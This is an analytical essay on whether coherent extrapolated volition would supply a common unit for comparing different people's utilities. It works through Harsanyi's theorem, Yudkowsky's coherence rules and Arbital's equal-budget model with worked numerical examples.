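# Would coherent extrapolated volition make interpersonal utility comparison computable?

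## Utility, units and extrapolated volition: what the question asks

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal for what a very powerful artificial intelligence should aim at. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) explained the idea with a man named Fred, who has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Handing him box A would respect his decision but leave him without the diamond. In another sense, Fred wants box B, since he would have chosen it if he had known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls what a person wants in this second sense their volition.

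On most questions, a person's volition differs from their current wants by more than one missing fact. Fred might need years of education, more time to think, or to lose a hatred he already disapproves of. Yudkowsky used the term "the dynamic" for the procedure that would take in facts about a person, perhaps a complete readout of the brain, and output that person's extrapolated volition. He described its inner workings as "something complicated". When run on everybody, the dynamic should find what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had grown up farther together. What each person would want after these changes is called their extrapolated preferences. The AI would act on these preferences where they cohere, which depends on both how many people want something and how strongly they want it.

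Fred's case involves only one person. Suppose that Fred and a neighbour still want incompatible things after all this improvement. One natural approach is to ask which of them would gain more or, more generally, to add up everyone's gains and losses and pick the outcome with the largest total. That requires an interpersonal comparison, a claim that one person's gain in utility is larger than, smaller than or equal to another's. People make such claims all the time. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist John Harsanyi (2008) gives the example of someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert, who will surely consider which friend would enjoy it most. Many economists have still distrusted these comparisons, at least since Lionel Robbins attacked them in 1932, and part of the difficulty can be traced precisely to how utility numbers are derived from preferences. CEV is supposed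 to produce much better preferences. The question is whether these would come with a common unit, remove the need for one, or leave somebody to choose one.

### From gambles to numbers

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes. If the numbers only have to reflect an order of preference, any numbers in that order will do. Someone who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam can have utilities of 3, 2 and 1, or of 1000, 2 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses these three holiday destinations to show how gambles can also determine the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities. The traveller chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the chance of Cardiff changes until they no longer care which they get. If this happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from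 Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 0.75, the same as the expected utility of the lottery (1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1).

Frank Ramsey in 1926 and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944 built general theories on this trick. If a person's preferences over gambles meet a few conditions, such as covering every pair of options and never running in a circle, then we can assign numbers to the outcomes so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected number.

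The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary, though. Putting Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5 puts Bangkok at 4, still three quarters of the way up, and the new numbers fit exactly the same choices between exactly the same lotteries. In general, if u is a utility function for some person, then so is

u′ = a·u + b

for any positive a and any b. (In the example a is 4 and b is 1.) The constant b moves the zero point. The multiplier a changes the unit, which is the size of one step on the scale. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way, except that anyone can check one thermometer against the other by putting both in the same bath. Preferences over gambles come with no such bath.

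Changing the unit and zero point of a person's utility scale preserves the ratios between that person's own utility differences, but not the ratios between one person's differences and another's. If a traveller's utility difference between Amsterdam and Bangkok is three times the difference between Bangkok and Cardiff, it remains so on any such scale. *Decision Theory* gives the example of two travellers who agree about every option and every lottery, though for one of them Cardiff is a dream come true and for the other it is the best of a bad lot. Convergence may therefore not solve the problem, because two people could converge completely in what they prefer and still have very different amounts at stake. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* makes the general point that utility functions alone give no meaning to the claim that Alice's difference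 between coffee and tea is twice Bob's difference between beer and vodka.

Real people do not meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that human psychology does not run on utility functions. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal on an explanatory website, discusses someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No utility function fits these preferences. Extrapolation could help, and the page suggests working out what this person would ask for after learning about preference reversals in general and their own in particular. Extrapolation might not give everyone preferences that meet the conditions, but even if it did, those preferences would not supply a unit for comparing one person's utility with another's.

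### Ana and Ben

Suppose the extrapolation dynamic works perfectly on two people, Ana and Ben. They know everything relevant and have heard every argument, but they still disagree about four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Ana | Ben | Total | Ben, doubled | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Z | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| W | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

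On the original numbers, X wins by 1.1 to 1.0. Ben's 0.4 for W means he is indifferent between W and a lottery with a 40 per cent chance of Y, his favourite, and a 60 per cent chance of Z, his least favourite. If we double all his numbers, W gets 0.8, which is 40 per cent of Y's new value of 2, so he is still indifferent. His preferences over all other gambles also stay the same, but Y now wins by 2.0 to 1.2.

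A much smaller change than doubling would have been enough. If we multiply Ben's column by k, X totals 1 + 0.1k and Y totals k, so Y beats X once k exceeds 10/9, or about 1.11. Z and W cannot win at any positive k, because Ben prefers X to Z and Y to W and Ana is indifferent within each pair, so the unit affects only whether X or Y wins.

A convenient test for any method of combining preferences is to double one person's numbers, run the method again, and see whether the selected outcome changes. If it does, the method relies on a unit that has to come from something other than that person's preferences. Passing the test doesn't show that a method is good, since a rule that always gives Ana what she wants would pass. A change in the outcome does not always mean the method is flawed, either. If some further fact about Ben established that his step from Z to Y was as large as Ana's step from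 Y to X, then doubling his number to 2 would misdescribe him, and the total should change.

### Gains, levels and weights

"Ben would gain more from Y than Ana would lose" compares gains, whereas "Ben is worse off under Z than Ana is under Y" compares levels, meaning how well off each person is, regardless of what they gained or lost. Ranking options by total utility for a fixed group requires only that gains be comparable. Adding 10 to each of Ben's numbers raises every total by 10, so X stays ahead.

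Other rules do need levels. Harsanyi contrasts the utilitarian sum with the maximin principle in John Rawls's theory of justice, which favors the arrangement whose worst-off member is best off. On the original numbers, maximin picks X, because the worse-off person gets 0.1 under X and 0 under every other outcome. Adding 10 to each of Ana's numbers makes Ben the worse-off person under every outcome, so maximin switches to Y, although nobody's preferences have changed and the utilitarian sum would rank the outcomes as before.

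Comparisons of levels can supply a common unit. Suppose Ana in one situation is exactly as well off as Ben in one of his, and the same is true of a second pair of situations in which both are better off. Then Ana's gain between her two situations equals Ben's gain between his. Since gambles have already fixed the proportions within each person's scale, this one matched gain is enough to convert all of one scale into the other. Harsanyi concludes that anyone who accepts gamble-based utilities and comparisons of levels must also accept comparisons of gains.

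The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* puts the missing information in exact form. If gains are not comparable between people, two sets of utility functions carry the same information whenever each person's numbers in one set turn into their numbers in the other by

u′ᵢ = aᵢ·uᵢ + bᵢ

where the multiplier aᵢ and the constant bᵢ may differ from person to person. If gains are comparable, the multiplier must be the same for everyone and only the constants may differ. So for n people a common unit means settling n − 1 ratios between multipliers. For Ana and Ben it means settling one.

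A person's weight is the multiplier that their utility receives in the sum, and it expresses how much that person counts. One example on Arbital is a CEV that extrapolates seven named people "with equal weight". A reader's comment on the page lists alternatives: equal weight for every living person, every creature that one could plausibly extrapolate, or every human who has ever lived; weight in proportion to present influence; and weight for the people who would have existed in future generations. These are disputes about who should count and for how much, and measuring Ben's gain more accurately would not resolve them.

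Units and weights are easy to confuse because of what happens to them in a sum. Write w for a person's weight and a for the multiplier that puts their numbers into the common unit:

total = w(Ana)·a(Ana)·u(Ana) + w(Ben)·a(Ben)·u(Ben)

Only the products w·a affect the ranking of outcomes. The last column of the table is the same whether Ben's gains are twice as large as in the first numbers and he counts the same as Ana, or the first numbers were right and he counts double. The first would be a discovery about Ben, and the second a decision to favour him. So "everyone gets equal weight" has no definite meaning until the units are settled. Someone who wanted Y to win could double Ben's numbers, give both people a weight of 1, and truthfully report that the weights were equal.

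The ambiguity appears in a discussion of utility monsters, imaginary beings who get so much more utility from resources than anyone else that they could end up with everything in a utilitarian world. In the comments on *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant proposes multiplying the monster's utility function by a small coefficient. This works arithmetically, but it is unclear whether the coefficient corrects an inflated scale or discounts a being whose gains really are enormous, and these two uses need quite different defences.

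### Harsanyi's theorem and the weights it leaves open

If adding up causes so much trouble, a designer might prefer a method that uses only what each person's preferences contain. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem is the standard obstacle, and Amartya Sen extended it in 1970 to utilities that come from gambles. In Sen's version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, rescaling any one person's utilities must leave the social ranking alone, which amounts to making the doubling test an axiom. With more than two outcomes, no rule can satisfy this axiom and also meet all of the following conditions:

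- it works for every possible combination of utility functions;
- it produces a complete ranking without cycles;
- it ranks one outcome above another whenever everybody does;
- it ranks any two outcomes using only people's utilities for those two;
- it makes nobody a dictator.

With comparable units, some rules, including the plain sum, meet all five conditions. Normalisation rules set everyone's unit by making some property of their utility functions equal, such as the distance from best to worst. They avoid the result by dropping the pair-by-pair condition.

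Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, derived sums of utility in a different way. His aggregation theorem assumes that each person's preferences over gambles meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, that the social ranking of gambles meets them too, and that the social ranking places two options equally whenever every person is indifferent between them. The last premise is a Pareto condition; the usual stronger form adds that whatever everybody prefers must rank higher. These premises imply that social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus perhaps a constant.

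The reasoning can be sketched with Ana and Ben. If Ana assigns two options the same utility, and so does Ben, the Pareto premise implies that the options have the same social value. Social value therefore depends only on the pair of utilities. If a fair coin decides between X and Y, Ana's utility for the toss is the average of her utilities for X and Y, and Ben's is the average of his. The social ranking also goes by expected value, so the social value of the toss is the average of the social values of X and Y. The same holds for any two options and any odds. A function that always turns averages of inputs into averages of outputs is linear, so social value equals w(Ana)·u(Ana) + w(Ben)·u(Ben) plus a constant.

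The LessWrong post applies the theorem to CEV, with the AI's own preferences in place of the social ranking, and uses it to argue against people who would like the AI to value equality for its own sake. Suppose a planner scores each outcome by the total minus the gap between Ana and Ben, and there is a fifth outcome that each of them values at 0.4, which scores 0.8. X scores 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2 and Y scores 1.0 − 1.0 = 0, so a coin toss between X and Y is worth only 0.1 to the planner, who picks the fifth outcome. But Ana's expected utility from the toss is 0.5 and Ben's is 0.55, so both would prefer the toss. A planner who cared about the gap between people's prospects, rather than the gap in the final result, would also choose the toss here. However, that planner would prefer the toss to X for certain and to Y for certain, which violates the second premise. Some people will think the second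 premise is the one to drop.

Extrapolation would help with one of the theorem's assumptions, that everyone assigns the same probabilities to the same gambles. Theorists who have tried to combine preferences without this assumption have mostly found impossibility results. One commenter on the post replied that the AI's probabilities would be more accurate than anyone else's, so the Pareto condition could refer to what people would want if they knew the odds as well as the AI did. Similar reasoning applies in the example of Fred and his boxes.

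In the post's formulation, the AI maximises a weighted sum of utilities "for some set of scalars", but Harsanyi's premises do not determine those scalars. Using the original numbers, the AI chooses X if the weights are 1 and 1, and Y if they are 1 and 2. Both rankings satisfy Harsanyi's assumptions because they are coherent and never go against a unanimous preference. Given a social ranking that meets these conditions, one can work backwards to the products of weight and unit that it implies, but the builder of a CEV starts with the people and has to find the ranking. The post opens by describing the obvious procedure as agreeing on some way to normalise everyone's utility function and then adding the results. Harsanyi's theorem is a strong argument for adding them, but it does not determine which normalisation to use.

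Sen and the economist John Weymark raised a separate objection, that Harsanyi did not connect gamble-based utilities with well-being. Even if he showed that overall good is a sum of these utilities, they argued, the result is not utilitarianism without that connection. *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* defends Harsanyi by denying that "well-being" has a precise quantitative meaning of its own that gamble-based utility could fail to match. Both pairs of weights satisfy the theorem's premises, whoever is right about what each person's numbers measure.

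### What would count as computable

For the question to be interesting, "computable" has to mean more than that a computer can do the arithmetic, since a programmer can simply write "multiply Ben's utilities by 2". Arbital gives an example of a more demanding sense. Two honest scientists, Millikan and Nannikan, disagree about the mass of the electron. Millikan believes it is 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams and Nannikan 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴. Neither wants the other's figure programmed into an AI, and neither would be happy with 9.1 × 10⁻³¹ as a compromise. They could still agree to give the AI the rules of probability and a preference for simple hypotheses and let it work out the mass. They would then have agreed on an "effectively computable question" while expecting different answers. Arbital presents CEV as a question of this kind for people who disagree about morality, and adds that agreeing is easier while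 nobody has seen the answer.

Computable here means that a stated procedure yields an answer from stated facts, in principle, with no further value judgement. The facts may include the complete state of every brain on Earth, and the calculation may be far beyond any machine that anyone could build. Yudkowsky himself thought that the social side of the extrapolation was probably intractable to predict in practice, and relied on estimates of how unpredictable the results were. None of this counts against computability in the present sense, but a need for further value judgements does. If two people can accept all the same facts about Ana and Ben, follow the procedure exactly and still put different multipliers in Ben's column, then the procedure was incomplete, and whoever completes it decides between X and Y.

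A rule for choosing the multiplier would complete them, but the rule needs a justification too. Ana and Ben will notice that some rules give her X and others give him Y. Millikan and Nannikan can defer to a method because the electron has a mass that does not depend on which method they pick. It is much less clear whether a similarly independent fact underlies a comparison between Ana and Ben, and whether extrapolation would reveal it.

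## How the proposal measures the strength of a wish

In Yudkowsky's 2004 essay, a wish counts for more if many people share it, if they hold it strongly, and if the dynamic can establish clearly that they would have it. This is looser than giving everyone a utility function and adding up the results. The essay contains no formula for it, but it has enough detail to show where a common unit would be needed.

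### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky used three quantities to describe how well the dynamic can determine a person's volition. He called them ad hoc and expected to replace them once he had worked out more of the theory.

Spread is unpredictability in the result of the extrapolation. Someone might predictably want a banana tomorrow, or might predictably have a 30 per cent chance of wanting one. The uncertainty could come from quantum randomness, unknown facts, or a calculation too large to carry out. Extrapolation can reduce spread as well as increase it. For example, a person torn between living in Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were nicer.

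A volition is muddled when it contradicts itself. A person's volition about bananas is muddled if they would not want the banana once they got it, but would complain indignantly if they didn't get it. Fred's volition would also be muddled if he refused even to consider that the diamond might be in box B, refused to discuss what should happen if he was wrong, and was still indignant when box A turned out to be empty.

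Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated volition to the person as they are now, and how firm the steps leading to it were. At a short distance, the person would readily agree once they heard the explanation. At a medium distance they would need a long education first, and at a long distance they would find the result incomprehensible. In Yudkowsky's example of medium distance, Fred has decided to kill Steve. Fred gives high-minded reasons, but the real one is hatred, which he believes is never a reason to kill. With less hatred he would be horrified at the plan, so the dynamic leaves it out of his volition.

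Spread and muddle are separate from strength. A person can have a clear and predictable preference for bananas that hardly matters to them, or a passionate but muddled one. Spread is fairly easy to compare between people, because a 30 per cent chance means the same for Ana as for Ben. Muddle is harder to compare. A dynamic could count how many of a person's choices contradict each other, or it could estimate how upset the person would be either way, but the second method already requires comparing feelings between people.

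### Sixty per cent against ten

Yudkowsky defined extrapolated volitions as coherent when many of them agree strongly, have little muddle or spread on the matter, and face no strong disagreement. Coherence rises as more people actively agree and falls as more actively disagree, though muddled opponents lower it less. It also rises when people hold their wishes with "stronger emotions or more settled philosophy". He added that it should be easier to counter coherence than to create it.

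In Yudkowsky's example, a minor and muddled preference of 60 per cent of humanity might be countered by a strong, unmuddled preference of 10 per cent. If we ignore the muddle and take a population of 100, ten people can balance sixty only if their wishes are, on average, six times as strong. This is a full interpersonal comparison, and a demanding one, because the outcome depends on the ratio between the strengths of different people's wishes, which preferences over gambles do not supply.

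If "strong" only means strong by each person's own standards, everyone's most important wish counts as equally strong. That would work as a procedure, but it would still compare wishes between people, by stipulating that the dearest wish of someone who cares about very little is equal to the dearest wish of someone who cares intensely.

Yudkowsky also did not say how to weigh "stronger emotions" against "more settled philosophy". Suppose Ana is in tears over a proposal she has only recently begun to think about, while Ben calmly opposes it after thirty years of reflection. If Ana scores 8 for emotion and 2 for settledness, and Ben scores 3 and 6, then adding the scores makes Ana's wish stronger, by 10 to 9, but counting settledness double makes Ben's stronger, by 15 to 12. Even these sums assume that Ana's 8 for emotion and Ben's 3 are on the same scale. Neither score need match the utilities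 inferred from choices between gambles. Ben might be calm and thoroughly settled, yet unwilling to take even a small risk to get his way.

Psychologists also have several ways to measure the strength of actual people's attitudes. The review *Attitude Strength* (2023) uses the term to mean whatever makes attitudes durable and impactful. It concludes that researchers can measure each property of a strong attitude both structurally and by subjective report, and that both kinds of measure are useful. Anyone who wants to predict behaviour can use whichever measure predicts it best. A dynamic that has to settle a conflict between Ana and Ben can't choose a measure this way, because no later observation would show which measure gave the right winner.

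Extrapolation can also change the scores. Fred hopes to become a being who hates nobody, and if the dynamic takes him there, it removes one of his strongest emotions. This seems right for his plan to kill Steve. But somebody else might wish to become serene about everything while keeping all their other values. If emotion determines the strength of a wish, extrapolating this person towards their ideal would shift influence from them to people whose ideal is a life of passion. Probably neither group would regard this as fair.

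### A schematic formula

The following formula is a reconstruction, and Yudkowsky might not have accepted it. It puts the parts of his definition together in the simplest way, for a single proposal that the AI could act on:

C = Σᵢ dᵢ · sᵢ · (1 − mᵢ) · (1 − rᵢ)

The sum runs over all people, and the AI acts on the proposal if C is greater than some threshold T.

| Term | Meaning | Does it need a common unit? |
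|---|---|---|
| dᵢ | Direction: +1 for support, 0 for indifference, −k for opposition, with k above 1 | No, but somebody has to choose k |
| sᵢ | Strength of the person's wish | Yes |
| mᵢ | Muddle, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete) | Only if it depends on how intensely the person would feel |
| rᵢ | Spread, from 0 (fully predictable) to 1 (no telling) | No, if it depends only on probabilities |
| T | Coherence required before the AI acts | Yes, the same unit as sᵢ |

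The number k represents the idea that countering coherence should be easier than creating it. T also has to vary with the proposal, because Yudkowsky separated coherence from influence, his term for what the AI does on behalf of coherent wishes. Preventing a narrow range of futures should take less consensus than steering humanity into one. Distance, muddle and spread should also weaken the case for positive action faster than the case for preventing something. Yudkowsky's example was an 80 per cent probability that our unimaginably distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can grasp. He thought this a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes.

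The 60 per cent case looks less extreme with numbers in the formula. If each of the sixty supporters has a strength of 1 and a muddle of 0.5, together they contribute 30. Suppose the ten opponents have no muddle, nobody has any spread, and T is 0. If k is 1, the opponents can block the proposal when their wishes are three times as strong as the supporters', rather than six times. If opposition counts double, 1.5 times is enough. The discount for muddle and the caution about acting both lower the ratio of strengths that the minority needs, but the result still depends on that ratio.

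The doubling test from Ana and Ben's table leads to the same conclusion. If k is 1 and the opponents have a strength of 2, they total 20 against 30, and the proposal goes ahead. If the opponents' numbers are doubled, they win by 40 to 30. Doubling everybody's numbers would be harmless if T were 0, but with a positive T it could carry a proposal over the threshold. A designer could fix this by requiring some ratio of support to opposition, such as three to one, but the relative sizes of different people's strengths would still be missing.

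### Counting heads

If every sᵢ is 1, and the designer drops k and the discounts, the formula becomes a vote. Elsewhere in the essay, Yudkowsky often wrote as if CEV would decide this way. He suggested letting "the majority volition" choose whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees, and asked a critic of collective decisions whether they were sure they didn't want a tyranny of the 95 per cent majority. To someone who worried about inalienable rights, he replied that if most of extrapolated humanity did not perceive such a right, that majority might win. He strongly disliked the idea of weighting volitions by wisdom and kindness, but wrote that if people wanted to do so, a majority vote of extrapolated volitions would have to decide how to judge those qualities. He also expected direct voting to replace CEV once people's decisions were close enough to their volitions.

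A vote passes the doubling test because doubling someone's utility numbers doesn't give their ballot more weight. It also fits Yudkowsky's view that the programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else. But a vote ignores how strongly people feel. The political scientists Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory*, gave an example in which two couples are deciding after dinner whether to play bridge, go to the movies, listen to chamber music or sit and chat. One of them, Mr Smith, is too tired to concentrate on bridge, while the other three have only slight preferences. If those all favour bridge, he loses by three votes to one, although most hosts would choose something else.

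Counting votes and weighing the strength of wishes can give opposite answers in one of Yudkowsky's own examples. He imagined that only 20 per cent of people are nice and that the other 80 per cent support a rule letting anyone with computing power use it as they please, even to create innocent sentient beings and torture them. He wrote that the vote passes because the rule harms no voters except those who care about fairness. But the rule might well fail under his definition of coherence. Most of the 80 per cent might have only a mild interest in the rule, while the 20 per cent would presumably be appalled and could block it if their wishes were more than four times as strong (or more than twice as strong, if opposition counts double).

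Perhaps "majority" in these passages is shorthand for whichever side has more coherence behind it. The remark about chimpanzees supports this reading, because it describes coherence as producing a single decision and then calls the result the majority volition. This reading makes the essay consistent, but then the talk of votes cannot supply the missing strengths. Literal votes would not need strengths, but they would contradict the claim that 10 per cent might counter 60, and they would leave Ana and Ben tied between X and Y.

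### The rules that moved out of the first design

Yudkowsky changed his mind about the role of these rules while he was finishing the essay, and left the change visible in the text. He had been treating CEV both as an initial dynamic, the first procedure the AI runs to find out what people want it to do next, and as a description of a pleasant world to live in. He now regarded the rules about coherence and influence as "auxiliary dynamics" belonging to the pleasant world. The initial dynamic might still include them, but only if they did not make it too hard to replace that dynamic with a better one.

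His reason was that rules for balancing one group against another tend to produce compromise, and a system that has to compromise on everything can hardly ever drop that requirement. He wanted a "sufficiently strong win" to be able to rewrite the initial dynamic entirely.

It would therefore be unfair to treat the definition of coherence as a finished specification that Yudkowsky stood behind. But the revised proposal still needs one. An initial dynamic that turns billions of volitions into a single decision has to combine them somehow, and identifying a "sufficiently strong win" requires measuring strength or counting people, just as a compromise does. Even if extrapolated people choose the rules for combining wishes, their first choice has to use some rule that the programmers supplied.

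### Equal shares of influence

The later account on Arbital, last updated in 2023, keeps the main idea of the 60 per cent case. A CEV is "not necessarily a majority vote", and a few people's strong extrapolated preference can counterbalance many people's weak one. In Arbital's example, most of humanity would probably not get huge amounts of utility from hurting animals in a world with superintelligence, so a small group that strongly opposes it, such as vegans, should be able to prevent it without needing to seize control of the algorithm.

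Under the new mechanism, each person starts with equal weight and can direct a limited amount of influence toward the questions that matter most to them. This idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model for moral uncertainty. Arbital describes someone who cares about animals using part of their "voting strength", or their share of Earth's "destiny-determination", to protect them.

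Suppose 100 people each have 100 points to divide among all the questions that the AI will settle. Two of them put all their points, 200 in total, toward protecting animals. To outweigh them, the other 98 would each have to put just over 2 points toward being allowed to hurt animals, and they probably have better uses for their points. Doubling one person's utility numbers makes no difference, because all their stakes double together and they divide their points as before. So unlike the 2004 definition, this version does not require finding out whose feelings are stronger.

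The proposal gives everyone the same total number of points. A person with one concern puts 100 points on it, and a person with ten equal concerns puts 10 on each. The first person may care ten times as much about their issue as the second does about any of theirs, or may just care about fewer things. The points measure how concentrated a person's concerns are, and they match strength across people only if everyone has the same amount at stake overall. Equal budgets may well be fair, but fairness has to be the argument for them, because the procedure doesn't establish how much people care.

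Arbital also sometimes relies on strength in the other sense. It considers a world in which 90 per cent of people are "selfish bastards", who would get enough utility from being personal God-Emperors to override a horrified minority, even in a parliamentary model. With fixed budgets, if a minority of ten put all 1,000 of their points into stopping the God-Emperors, the ninety could outvote them with a little over 11 points each. Whether they would do so depends on what else each of them wants, not on how much utility they would get compared with the minority. "Enough utility" therefore means either a large enough share of each selfish person's own concerns or a large enough amount on a common scale, and a wish could easily have one without the other.

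For small conflicts, Arbital recommends no measure of strength. If two people want juice but can have only one kind, and no kind pleases both, it is helpful to pick a juice that one likes and the other is "meh" about, and to decide who wins with a coin flip or something similar. The AI should leave a matter alone where extrapolated volitions don't cohere, as they might not over pizza toppings.

If CEV acted only where everyone agreed, it would never have to compare the strength of people's wishes, because an outcome that everybody prefers has the larger total under any positive weights. But a rule of complete agreement would give each of billions of people a veto, and neither version of CEV has one. Arbital refers to what "most existing humans" would want, and Yudkowsky's definition excludes only strong disagreement, so something has to determine when opposition is weak enough to override.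 Very lopsided cases need only a rough answer. If 99 per cent favour a measure and 1 per cent oppose it, the opponents would have to care more than 99 times as much on average to tip a plain sum, and one might feel safe in ruling that out. Yudkowsky guesses that people would want CEV to provide emergency first aid and leave the rest of humanity's work to humanity, which would help to limit it to cases like this. Even so, ruling out such a large difference in how much people care is an interpersonal comparison, which preferences alone cannot justify.

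## What agreement among extrapolated people would supply

Unanimity would make interpersonal comparison unnecessary, and extrapolation is supposed to bring people closer to it. How much this helps depends on what people come to agree about, because several kinds of partial agreement would leave the problem of finding a common unit of utility unsolved.

### From full agreement to a shared type of wish

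Suppose extrapolation led everyone to rank all outcomes and all gambles alike. Let u be a utility function that fits the shared ranking. Each person's own utility function can then differ from u only in its unit and zero point, so person i has

uᵢ = aᵢ·u + bᵢ

with aᵢ positive. Multiplying each person's utility by a positive weight wᵢ and adding up gives

Σ wᵢ·uᵢ = (Σ wᵢ·aᵢ)·u + Σ wᵢ·bᵢ

The bracket is a positive number and the last term is a constant, so the total ranks every outcome and gamble exactly as u does. Doubling one person's numbers makes the bracket larger but doesn't change the ranking, so an AI could serve these people perfectly without knowing any of the aᵢ.

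The calculation would not reveal any of them either, so it would not show whether the shared favourite matters more to Ana or to Ben. This matters once someone dissents. Suppose 99 people agree about everything and prefer P to Q, each by 1 on their own scale, and a newcomer prefers Q to P by 50 on hers. P wins by 99 to 50 if everyone's units are worth the same, but loses by 99 to 100 if one of her units is worth two of theirs. The agreement among the 99 does not show which is correct.

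Agreement about outcomes is also not enough if people differ about gambles. Cleo and Dan live in a town that may receive a grant of 100 million, 50 million or nothing, and both want as much as possible. On a scale where each values the full grant at 1 and no grant at 0, Cleo values 50 million at 0.9 because it would pay for most of what she wants, while Dan values it at 0.2 because he mainly wants a bridge that would cost more. The town can take 50 million for certain or toss a coin for 100 million or nothing. The certain grant totals 1.1 and the toss 1.0. If Dan's numbers are doubled, the totals become 1.3 and 1.5, so the toss has the higher total. Even a very powerful AI would be somewhat uncertain about the results of its actions, so in practice it would always be choosing between gambles.

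People might share only a type of wish. If Ana wants Ana to flourish and Ben wants Ben to flourish, their wishes are of the same type but can require different things to happen. In a simple example from *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Sarma, 2017), two people who each want at least one apple have no conflict if there are two apples, but probably do if there is only one. Sarma argues that an AI can be aligned with human values without making everyone agree, provided it has the resources to satisfy them all.

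A very powerful AI might make ordinary goods such as apples abundant. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether future people would come to share a moral view, accepts that self-interested wishes usually become less pressing as wealth grows. But some do not. For example, a person might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, collect galaxies for their own sake, or want more galaxy-sized works of art than a rival has, which two rivals cannot both achieve however wealthy they are. Abundance would make conflicts over ordinary goods rarer, but the remaining conflicts would still need a common unit or some other way to settle them.

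### Whether extrapolation would bring people together

Yudkowsky gave several reasons to expect wishes to cohere. People who disagree because they guessed differently about the facts would agree more if they knew more, and people who disagree because they solved a problem badly would agree more if they thought faster. Other disagreements come from impulses that would matter less if people were who they wish they were, or from decisions people would not want their volition to include. He also thought that the wishes of people who love everyone, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, would reinforce each other, while the wishes of two peoples who hate each other would cancel out.

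People who love everyone may still disagree about a good deal. On the first set of numbers for Ana and Ben, a kind person who takes both scales at face value will want X, while an equally kind person who thinks Ben's numbers should be doubled will want Y. If everyone became benevolent, each person would have to compare Ana's gain with Ben's to know what to want, and their wishes would reinforce each other here only if they made the comparison in the same way.

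The AI is meant to act only where wishes cohere, so the proposal does not depend on complete convergence. Where people's wishes could develop in several different ways, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to keep acceptable options open instead of choosing between them. He allowed for a small search: extrapolate far enough for medium-distance wishes to cohere, and if they don't, try the steps in one other order. If that fails too, the right conclusion is that humanity doesn't want anything in the relevant sense. Yudkowsky guessed that convergence was most likely where a need was most obvious. An approximate extrapolation might establish with 99 per cent confidence that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree on something, and he thought this might be enough to write the next version of the dynamic. About a fifth of humanity might still not agree, and somebody would have to weigh or ignore their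 possible losses.

Stuart Armstrong argues the opposite in *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, that extrapolation drives people apart. His examples are a fundamentalist Christian, a utilitarian, a Marxist and an extreme libertarian. Their ideologies reveal very little about their everyday conduct, since any of them may be rude or polite, arrogant or compassionate. The ideologies reveal more about how they vote and which charities they support, and most about how they would redesign the universe if they had complete power. A universe that one of them considered paradise would nearly always be hell for the others. Making people "more the people we wished we were" gives these grand ideals a larger role, so coherence becomes harder the further one extrapolates. He thinks the clause about growing up farther together only obscures this difficulty.

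Armstrong would rather find humanity's coherent volition first and extrapolate it afterwards. That order might keep more of the agreement people have in daily life, but it would require combining their present preferences. These lack a common unit just as extrapolated preferences do, and they still contain the errors that extrapolation is meant to remove.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the extrapolation should mostly bypass such abstract ideals and have people anticipate the concrete results that the AI anticipates, as if they were going to live through them. Telling a fundamentalist that God does not exist, and then modelling the outrage, would be the wrong way to extrapolate what the fundamentalist wants. He added that he hadn't formulated this issue explicitly when he wrote the original proposal, and was still unsure how to balance people's verbal decisions against their urges.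 Another commenter expected people to converge by compromising on a joint utility function, as part of a long historical trend towards cooperation. But a joint utility function for people who want different things needs weights, so they would first have to settle the question of units or bargain their way around it.

Forethought makes a more recent case against convergence. People's moral views may be close now only because people have done very little moral reflection. Similarly, two people who walk 10 metres from the same spot will still be close together, but after 100 miles even a slight difference in direction will separate them widely. People now agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of them, people will turn to what they want for its own sake, and a life optimised for pleasure may look very different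 from one optimised for getting what one wants.

Two people who became classical utilitarians, and so agreed to maximise total happiness, might still disagree about which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. The essay argues that if there are no moral facts independent of what people think, reflection leaves many such "free parameters" open, including the rate at which one good trades off against another and how far a person is willing to let reflection carry them from their present views. The rate at which Ana's gains trade off against Ben's looks like another such parameter.

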